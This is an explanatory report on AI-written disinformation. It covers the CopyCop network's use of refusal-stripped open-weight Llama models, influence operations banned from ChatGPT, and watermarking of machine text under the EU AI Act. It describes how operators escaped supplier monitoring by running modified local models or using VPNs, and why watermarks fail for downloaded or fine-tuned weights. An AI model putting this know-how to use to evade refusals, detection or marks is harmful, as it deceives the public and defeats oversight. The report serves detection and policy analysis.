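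The difference matters because the identification depends partly on a cutoff date. Recorded Future compares the January 2023 cutoff in the stray message with the March 2023 cutoff it gives for Llama 3.1. Its link for that date leads to Meta's documentation for the original Llama 3, so "3.1" is probably a slip. The match is loose anyway, since models often get their own cutoff dates wrong. Recorded Future then picked the two candidates because they were the most popular altered versions on Hugging Face and Ollama. Their popularity makes them sensible guesses, but nothing in the articles identifies either one.

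Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), a French team, later tested the attribution with different methods in *Propaganda Forensics*. They collected 2,646 French articles that 84 of the network's sites published between December 2024 and December 2025. They then asked seven models to rewrite texts and measured how much each model changed. The method assumes that models alter machine-written text less than human writing, because machine-written text already follows patterns that models tend to produce. The results supported the Llama 3 family but also suggested models from the French company Mistral. Both could be right, since a network with hundreds of sites may use more than one model. The results also depend on the wording of the rewriting prompt, so the method can't identify a particular model with much confidence.

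Better evidence may come from files from Dougan's own computers, which hackers published in November 2026. They include chats, emails and a reconstruction of the program he had written to mass-produce AI-assisted disinformation articles. Bernhard (2026) reports in *Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront* that the German newsroom CORRECTIV checked samples of the leak against other data. One person confirmed sending Dougan an email that appears in the leak. The source of the leak remains anonymous and says the files are incomplete.

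### Who ran it, and on what budget

The leak suggests that the network needed state backing but not much money or staff. Hock (2026) reports in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"* that a Moscow think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, financed Dougan's work. In 2022 and 2023, a man regularly sent Dougan proof of payment for running the fake websites. Earlier media reports place this man in a GRU sabotage unit. Another leak, which gnidaproject describes in *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, points to coordination with the office of Russia's president as well.

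Dougan seems to have earned very little. In *Johnny on the spot*, an article for the Russian exile outlet The Insider, Lyndell (2026) portrays him as broke, largely forgotten and furious about Russian internet censorship. He had worked as an IT consultant, and the job required about that level of skill, because the models that Recorded Future names run on a gaming graphics card and someone else had already modified them so they wouldn't refuse requests.

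Open weights don't guarantee that a project works. In spring 2024 a branch of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, commissioned a system to search news sites and social media for signs of dissent, and the developer built it on Meta's Llama 2. The project collapsed after a year and a half, according to Meduza's *The Russian 'counterterrorism' unit behind Alexei Navalny's poisoning* (2026). A surveillance system has to interpret text correctly, so it can tolerate fewer errors than a fake local newspaper, which can keep publishing after a clumsy article.

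### Scale and reach

CopyCop grew quickly after its exposure. Recorded Future had counted more than 300 new CopyCop websites in 2025 by September, including 141 aimed at France, 94 at Germany and 35 at the United States. Others published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, which the network had not used before. A network can add languages at little expense if its model writes them passably.

Most of the machine-written articles were there to make the sites look like working newspapers to visitors who followed a link, not to persuade them. They filled the pages around a smaller number of invented stories, which people prepared by hand. Only six of the 35 American sites had carried the network's own stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 just republished rewritten news.

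The stories that spread are the invented ones. In April 2024 one of the sites claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought a former home of King Charles for £20 million, and a single social media post about it got more than 250,000 views in a day. Recorded Future rates the network on the Brookings Institution's six-category Breakout Scale, which measures how far a story spreads. CopyCop's stories routinely reach the third and fourth categories, which means they spread across several platforms and sometimes into the mainstream press. Some have reached the fifth, where public figures repeat them.

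None of this shows whether readers believed the stories or voted differently. Euromaidan Press claimed in a headline that Storm-1516 produced more false claims in 2025 than the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik combined, but a count of claims is even weaker evidence of their effect. Even so, the EU imposed sanctions on Dougan and others in 2025, and in December of that year Germany summoned the Russian ambassador over interference in its federal election. Hock reports that the campaign went on to target two German state elections in 2026.

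The filler may also be aimed at AI models, since Dougan has said he wants to influence their output. A chatbot that searches the web may treat the same story on ten fake newspapers as confirmation from ten sources, even if the prose would not fool a person.

### Recognised by its mistakes

CopyCop escaped supplier control but failed to produce reliably evasive text. In Icard and colleagues' collection, 50 of the 84 sites had at least one article with traces of the instructions behind it. The researchers used a language model to find the traces and sorted them into three groups:

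- In 115 articles the model commented on its task.
- In 81, mostly on one site, it claimed an assigned identity, such as an expert with more than thirty years of experience.
- In 42, stray English appeared in the French text.

That makes 238 articles, or 9% of the total. The true figure may be slightly lower, because one of the English examples is an invitation to subscribe by email, which could have come from the website's template rather than a model.

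One article included a complete checklist, generated by the model, of its compliance with ten instructions. The items listed as completed included rewriting the story in French, removing references to other media, condemning Emmanuel Macron and Zelensky, and praising Vladimir Putin. The operators had published instructions that normally only a model supplier would see, in its logs.

Recorded Future suspects that altering the models contributed to these mistakes, since removing refusals can make a model worse at following instructions. Small models are also less reliable to begin with. But these factors can't fully explain the mistakes, because the articles from early 2024, which very likely came from OpenAI's unaltered models, contained the same kinds of leftovers, including the prompt that appeared more than 90 times. In both periods the operators published automatically and evidently didn't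 check the results.

A few mistakes are enough to expose a site that publishes a lot. If 9% of articles contain a trace and the traces fall at random, a site with 31 articles, about the average in the French collection, has a 95% chance of containing at least one. In fact, only 60% of sites contained one, because the traces were concentrated on some sites. Once investigators have identified one site, they can look for others connected to it. The 35 American sites, for instance, were all registered on the same day and almost certainly share a server.

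### Would a better model have helped?

The two models Recorded Future names are based on an April 2024 release, and newer open-weight models follow instructions much better. Altered copies of many of these newer models are available, so an operator could probably reduce the number of stray messages substantially without returning to a commercial supplier.

If a better model reduced the share of articles with traces from 9% to 0.1%, the chance of finding a trace on a site with 31 articles would fall to about 3%. Two or three of the 2,646 French articles would still contain traces, which might be enough to expose part of the network, but most sites would look clean. Investigators would have to depend more on shared servers, registration dates and repeated wording. Icard and colleagues found that nearly 10% of the network's articles shared more than half their sentences with another article,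 compared with 2.5% in a collection from the mainstream French press. A better model might also reduce this repetition, but the sites would still share servers.

There is no clear evidence that CopyCop has upgraded its models. Better open-weight models were available during much of the period that the French study covers, yet CopyCop still published articles with stray instructions in them. The operators may not have cared, since they have little reason to spend time improving filler if it only has to pass a quick glance.

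### Operations that stayed on commercial models

Other propagandists kept using ChatGPT, and OpenAI found and banned some of them. The table lists five operations from OpenAI's 2025 and 2026 threat reports.

| Operation | Origin | Reported | What the accounts did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneer Review | China | June 2025 | Wrote short comments, and replies to them, for several platforms |
| Rybar | Russia | February 2026 | Translated and wrote posts and batches of comments |
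| International Burke Institute | Russia | August 2026 | Promoted a supposed community of experts |
| Dark Clark | Russia | October 2026 | Wrote mostly internal reports, and some forged documents |
| Bogus Bylines | Iran | October 2026 | Helped place almost 100 articles under invented names |

Connecticut Public (2025) reported that Sneer Review's posts appeared on TikTok, X, Reddit and Facebook. A platform would have had to recognise each comment as fake, while OpenAI could see one customer asking for a post and then for replies to it that seemed to come from strangers.

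The controls on who may open an account worked less well. OpenAI does not offer its services in Russia, but the people behind Dark Clark got around that by hiding their location with VPNs, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Some operations also return after being banned. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) calls the operation Storm-2035 "recidivist". Another, Stop News, behaved in 2025 much as it had when OpenAI reported on it the year before (OpenAI, 2025).

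Some operators move to another supplier. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that an operation Anthropic had exposed that year was linked to the people behind A2Z, which OpenAI had shut down in 2024. Anthropic found them too, so the move didn't free them from supplier control the way running a private copy of Llama would have.

The most serious cases relied less on AI text than one might expect. OpenAI rated the severity of Dark Clark 5 out of 6 and Bogus Bylines 4, and Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that these were the first high-impact campaigns it had disclosed. Dark Clark ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose staff apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026) writes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that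 much of what the centre published seems to have been the staff's own research. Losing ChatGPT would have slowed the operators' paperwork, but the centre would still have had the staff and research that made it convincing.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), which covers Rybar, comes to a similar conclusion about reach. Some machine-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, and the popularity of the account that posted them seemed to matter most. OpenAI has an interest in concluding that its product wasn't decisive, but CopyCop's experience suggests the same.

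### What the suppliers' reports cannot count

The same February report contains the clearest example of an operation that went ahead without OpenAI. Someone linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested the campaign had taken place anyway. The status reports also described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run AI models, most of them Chinese.

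The refusal may have driven the operation to open-weight models, but the organisation had already run many other campaigns and may have been using local models all along. OpenAI learned of this only because one official wanted help with paperwork. If the official had used a local model for that too, the campaign would not have appeared in the report.

The number of operations in a supplier's reports depends on how many use its models and what share of those it catches. If 100 operations exist, 80 of them use commercial models, and the suppliers catch a quarter of those, they report 20. Suppose only 40 use commercial models the next year, but the suppliers have improved and catch half. They again report 20, although the number of operations running their own models has tripled from 20 to 60. A steady or rising count of bans therefore doesn't show whether many operations have moved to private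 models.

Suppliers could estimate how many operations they miss on commercial models by comparing lists of the ones they caught, much as biologists estimate the fish in a lake by marking some and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. If OpenAI caught 20 operations and Anthropic caught 10, with 5 on both lists, then OpenAI caught half of Anthropic's. If it also caught half of all operations on commercial models, there were about 40. The estimate would be rough, because an operation that one company catches is probably easier for the other to catch, especially if the two share information. It would also leave out operations that run only on their operators' own machines, which neither company can catch.

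Journalists and security companies can find such operations from the outside, but the sample they see is skewed toward careless operators. CopyCop left its prompts in published articles, put dozens of sites on one server and had an operator who showed his code on television. A network that used the same models more carefully would be much harder to find, and nobody knows how many such networks exist.

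## The European duty to mark machine-written text

Investigators can't count on detectors, or on mistakes like CopyCop's, to expose machine-written text. The European Union has instead tried making suppliers mark the text. Since 2 December 2026, this duty has applied to both new and old AI systems.

A hidden mark doesn't depend on how human the prose sounds, so it could expose a machine-written story that Pangram classifies as human-written. But to add the mark, the supplier has to control the software that picks the words, and with an open-weight model the user controls that software.

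### What Article 50(2) requires

The duty comes from Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as this is technically feasible at a reasonable cost. A provider is anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market or into service under their own name, even if they charge nothing for it.

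Article 50(2) exempts systems that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's input. Text corrected by a spelling checker therefore needs no mark, while an essay that a chatbot writes from a one-line request does. The article also exempts uses that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crimes. The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its other rules, but not from Article 50.

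The duty was due to start for everyone on 2 August 2026. A late amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply, but allowed no extra time for newer systems (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

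Some questions of scope depend on official guidance. In July the European Commission approved the content of its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), but noted that they would apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages.

### How a text watermark works

When someone copies a paragraph out of a chatbot, only the characters travel with it, so any mark has to be in the choice of words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues described a simple way to do this in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). The software repeats four steps for every token:

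1. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, as usual.
2. The software combines a secret key with the token or tokens just before, and uses the result to start a random number generator.
3. The generator divides the vocabulary into favoured tokens and the rest. The favoured share is γ, for example one half.
4. The software raises the scores of the favoured tokens a little and then draws the next token.

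If "overcast" and "grey" would fit equally well, the model picks the favoured one more often. If only one word is right, the boost is too small to change the result. The list of favoured words changes at every step, so readers don't keep seeing the same ones.

Anyone who has the key can rebuild the lists and count how many of a text's T tokens were favoured. They don't need the model. A person who knows nothing of the lists will hit a favoured token about γT times by chance. If the actual count is g, the test calculates

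z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance. Suppose that 130 of 200 tokens are favoured and γ is 0.5. Then

z = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2

A human text would score that high less than once in 50,000 times.

The mark is easier to detect in longer texts. If the favoured share stays at 65%, the formula reduces to z = 0.3√T. A tweet of 35 tokens scores 1.8, which about one human-written tweet in 26 would reach by chance. A story of 450 words, or roughly 600 tokens, scores 7.3, which makes detection almost certain. Human writing in the same document lowers the score, so adding 200 human-written tokens to the 200 in the example brings it down to about 3.

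Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which its researchers described in *Nature* in 2024, draws several candidate tokens according to the model's probabilities and then runs a knockout tournament between them, in which scores derived from the key decide each match. Averaged over many keys, each token keeps the probability that the model gave it, whereas the Kirchenbauer method raises the probability of favoured tokens.

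Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text for its Claude models. *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares it to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves are as unpredictable as with dice, but someone who knows pi can check afterwards where they came from. Raschka describes the same process for Claude, in which the key and the recent tokens produce scores for the candidate tokens, and sampling is more likely to pick those with favourable scores.

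Google DeepMind watermarked part of Gemini's traffic and found no significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, despite some critics' worry that watermarking must make prose worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking, says that quality suffers only in very short texts, according to a Euractiv report summarised in *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026).

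A watermark is also weak where the model has little choice of words. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". When Claude only corrects a person's grammar, it may change too few words for the mark to register. A translation by Claude carries the mark throughout, even if a person wrote the original. A positive result therefore shows that Claude probably handled the text at some point, but not who composed it. Anthropic says light editing probably won't remove the mark completely, while a rewrite that replaces every word will.

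Each key can be used to detect only its own supplier's text. A platform checking posts against 20 suppliers would have to run 20 tests, and the false alarms would add up, as they would with a separate detector for every model. Requiring a z-score of at least 4 on each test would limit false alarms to about one human post in 1,600 across all 20, but would also miss more of the shorter marked texts.

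### The code of practice and short texts

Article 50(2) doesn't prescribe a method of marking. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drafted by independent experts, fills in the details for companies that choose to sign it. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate in July, according to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*. Signing doesn't conclusively prove that a company complies. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the law, but can show its compliance in another way.

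The code requires signatories to use an invisible watermark for plain text. If the system exports a PDF or a Word document, the file must also carry digitally signed metadata that records its origin. Signatories must test, as far as technically feasible, whether their marks withstand paraphrasing, repeated translation and deliberate attempts to remove them. By 2 February 2027, they must make their detection tools work together, for instance through a shared service or a public signal in the text that shows which supplier's tool to use.

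The code does not require a watermark on texts shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 words, which exempts nearly every tweet and most product reviews. The posts in the Canadian study averaged about 35 tokens, so OpenAI would not have had to mark them under the code, even though it ran the models.

The threshold makes sense for judging a single short text, but less so for detecting astroturfing, where one operator publishes hundreds. Twenty marked tweets from one account contain about 700 tokens and, on the same assumptions as before, would together score 7.9. If suppliers also marked short texts, a platform could get strong evidence about an account even if it couldn't prove anything about a single post. When a chatbot writes fifty tweets in one answer, the answer is long enough to need a mark, but once the tweets are posted separately, someone would have to collect them again to find it.

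Signatories must provide detection for free, though smaller services may charge heavy users. Because watermarks in plain text are less reliable than other marks, signatories may restrict detection of them to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations. A reader who doubts a product review would probably not have access. Signatories may also offer detection without marks, the kind Pangram and GPTZero provide, but the code does not require it because its drafters did not consider it mature enough to meet the legal standard.

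### How the rule for open weights disappeared

The European Commission's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (December 2025) would have covered open-weight models directly. Signatories that release such models were to "implement structural marking techniques encoded in the weights during model training". Another measure would have required all signatories that develop models to build output marking into their models before releasing them.

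According to the first draft's glossary, a mark of this kind has limited security because the key "must at least implicitly be shipped with the model". A supplier that hosts its model can keep the key on its own computers, but a developer that puts the pattern into public weights gives everyone what they need to study it.

By March 2026, the European Commission's *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) had dropped the separate measure. The chairs explained in the draft that they had made everything beyond the AI Act's obligations voluntary. The draft only "encouraged" developers to mark text at the model level. The final code keeps that word and defines it as optional and not legally required.

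The final code therefore contains no requirement specific to open weights, and what it does include for their developers is mild:

- It encourages them to build in watermarking, and to provide a detection tool before release, so that companies using the model can comply more easily.
- Most signatories must forbid users to tamper with metadata marks. For models under free and open-source licences, a note in the documentation that recommends leaving the marks alone is enough.
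- Signatories normally have to keep the keys that sign metadata secret, but the code makes an exception where a system runs on the user's own machine and can't protect them.

The reason is mostly legal. The duty in Article 50(2) falls on providers of AI *systems*, as the European Commission confirms on its page about the code's signatories. Weights are a model, which becomes part of a system when someone adds the software through which people use it. Meta provides a system when it runs a chatbot, but a model when it publishes only Llama's weights. A voluntary code could include more than the AI Act requires of Meta, but its drafters couldn't make the additions legally binding.

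Meta and Mistral, which have both published weights, are among the signatories. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Amazon are not on the Commission's list. Even a strict measure for open weights would have bound only the signatories.

### Why a downloaded model leaves the mark behind

The model does only the first of the four steps above. Separate software, which isn't part of the weights, does the other three. When someone downloads Llama and runs it with Ollama, the model supplies probabilities and Ollama draws the tokens with ordinary random numbers. The text therefore has no mark, even if the user did nothing to remove one and didn't know one was possible.

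A developer can publish watermarking software and recommend it, but can't make anyone use it. Google released code for SynthID-Text in 2024 so that other developers could add the method to their own models. A company that runs a chatbot on Llama and wants to obey the law can switch the watermark on and keep its own key, but CopyCop's operators have no reason to do so.

### Marks trained into the weights

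Researchers have tried to build a watermark's preference for certain words into the model itself. One way is to train the model to imitate watermarked text. If the training works, the model favours those words whatever software runs it. The watermark then has to survive what people ordinarily do with open-weight models, including fine-tuning them and compressing them to fit smaller machines.

*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) tests marked models fine-tuned on mathematics problems by looking for the mark in their 200-token answers to mathematics questions. The mark held up much less well there than in general web text. The test is realistic because people who tune a model for a task then use it for that task. Earlier work tended to test only on general text, which makes the mark look more durable than it is in practice.

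*OpenStamp* (August 2026) tests marks in Llama-2-7B more broadly. In one test, the researchers continued training the model on web pages with LoRA for up to 2,500 steps (about 60 million tokens) and measured the detection rate every 500 steps at a false positive rate of 1%. They also fine-tuned marked models to follow instructions and compressed others to eight or four bits per number. They cite the earlier finding that a mark can remain strong in general text while it weakens in a tuned model's answers.

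That finding matters more for evasive text than the amount of training does. A mark that survived training on sixty million tokens, about sixty times what the Canadian team paid to train GPT-4o on, could still be weak after training on 2,000 tweets. A person who trains a model on tweets wants it to write tweets, and the mark is likely to be weakest in those. There seem to be no published tests of such a mark after fine-tuning on one author's prose.

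The usual test standard, a 1% false positive rate, is also lenient. It corresponds to a z-score of about 2.3, far below the 4.2 in the worked example. Researchers can compare methods at that level, but an editor would want stronger evidence before accusing anyone.

### Which suppliers mark text today

The most detailed account, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, lists models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2 whose text carries a watermark. The watermark covers Anthropic's own apps and developer interface and, for nearly all the models, the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It applies worldwide because Anthropic has no lasting way to limit it to Europe. For six older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the default sampling settings.

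The detection tool is in private preview. Those who can apply to use it include regulators, the media, researchers, educational organisations and some businesses that need to check their own output. The mark contains no information about the user, so a match can't identify the user's account, as a search of stored outputs could.

Google has marked Gemini's text with SynthID since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*. It started with the Gemini app and website, and it is less clear how far the marking now extends to other developers' products that use Gemini. OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Mistral have signed the part of the code that covers marking, which commits them to watermarking longer texts from their systems, but a particular product may not do this yet.

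A watermark could add most when the supplier hosts the fine-tuned model. The supplier still samples the tokens after a customer has trained the model, so training can change the style without affecting the watermark. The imitations of novelists that Pangram missed were around 600 tokens each, long enough that a watermark from OpenAI would probably have made them easy to identify. Fine-tuning might even strengthen the watermark, because chat models tend to repeat themselves, and a model that varies its wording more offers more token choices that the watermarking key can influence.

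Suppliers may not use this advantage. Anthropic's list includes its own models but doesn't mention versions that customers have fine-tuned, such as those Amazon offered on Bedrock. Nothing technical prevents Amazon from marking the output of those versions too. OpenAI's fine-tuned GPT-4o models will shut down six weeks after the duty began to apply to older systems, so watermarking their output will have little time to make a difference.

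### Who must mark a model that someone else has tuned

Under the AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, becomes its provider. Article 50 has no such rule, so who has to mark the text depends on the general definition of a provider. The table shows how that definition applies in five common situations.

| Situation | Who has to mark the text |
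|---|---|
| A company sells a writing app that uses Claude | The company, which can rely on Anthropic's watermark |
| A company fine-tunes Llama and offers the result as a chatbot in the EU | The company, and not Meta |
| A company fine-tunes Llama for its own staff | The company, because putting a system into service includes doing so for one's own use |
| Somebody uploads fine-tuned weights to Hugging Face | Probably nobody, until someone builds a system with them |
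| A private person fine-tunes Llama at home | Unclear |

In the first case, the company remains responsible even though Anthropic adds the mark. Anthropic tells developers to assess for themselves what Article 50 requires of their products. The code likewise lets a signatory use another company's watermark, but the signatory keeps the legal duty.

This is separate from a rule about models, though people sometimes confuse the two. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. For gpt-oss-120b, that would be about 700,000 GPU-hours, while the longest run in the Canadian study took about three hours. Even someone who exceeded the threshold would mainly take on duties about documentation and copyright.

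A private user of a commercial chatbot has no duty to mark anything. The AI Act calls people who use a system "deployers", but the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. A student who hands in an essay from ChatGPT may break the university's rules but doesn't breach Article 50.

It is less clear whether the duty applies to the student who trains Llama at home. Read literally, the definition of a provider includes an individual who develops a system and puts it into service for their own use, and the exemption for personal activity mentions only deployers. The EU probably didn't mean to make hobbyists watermark their own emails, and a court might well avoid that result. The question hardly matters in practice, because the duty would be as hard for an authority to enforce as a licence is for a developer. Article 50 also doesn't forbid individuals to remove a mark.

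Article 50(4) of the AI Act formally applies to professional propagandists. It requires anyone who uses AI to write text that informs the public on matters of public interest to disclose that the text is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act also covers users outside the EU if the output is used inside it. CopyCop's French articles seem to fall under this duty, since the operators evidently published them without reading them. However, the EU has already imposed sanctions on Dougan, and a fine is unlikely to achieve more against an operator in Moscow.

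### China and California

China's rules cover text and go further than the EU's in several ways. The *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since 1 September 2025, require services to put a visible notice at the beginning, end or a suitable place in the middle of certain kinds of machine-written text. Services must also record the text's origin in the file's metadata, and they are encouraged but not required to add watermarks. Platforms must check uploaded files for this metadata and warn readers when they find signs that content is AI-generated. People who post machine-written content must declare it, and nobody may maliciously delete, alter or hide a label or supply tools for doing so.

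These rules would still miss much evasive text. Metadata is lost when somebody copies the words into a post. A user can also ask for text without the visible notice, but the service must then explain the user's responsibilities and keep a record for at least six months. That record could help an investigator, as OpenAI's logs could. The Measures apply to services offered to the public in China, so they don't require a mark in the weights of Qwen or DeepSeek that someone downloads elsewhere.

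California's AI Transparency Act requires the makers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to mark images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool, but it does not cover text. Legislators postponed its start from January to August 2026.

The Californian law covers more of the supply chain than Article 50(2). A supplier that licenses its system to another company must require that company to keep the marking function, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the company has disabled the function. From January 2027, websites that offer models for download may not knowingly host a system that does not add the required marks. This rule would affect Hugging Face, but only for models that make pictures, video or sound.
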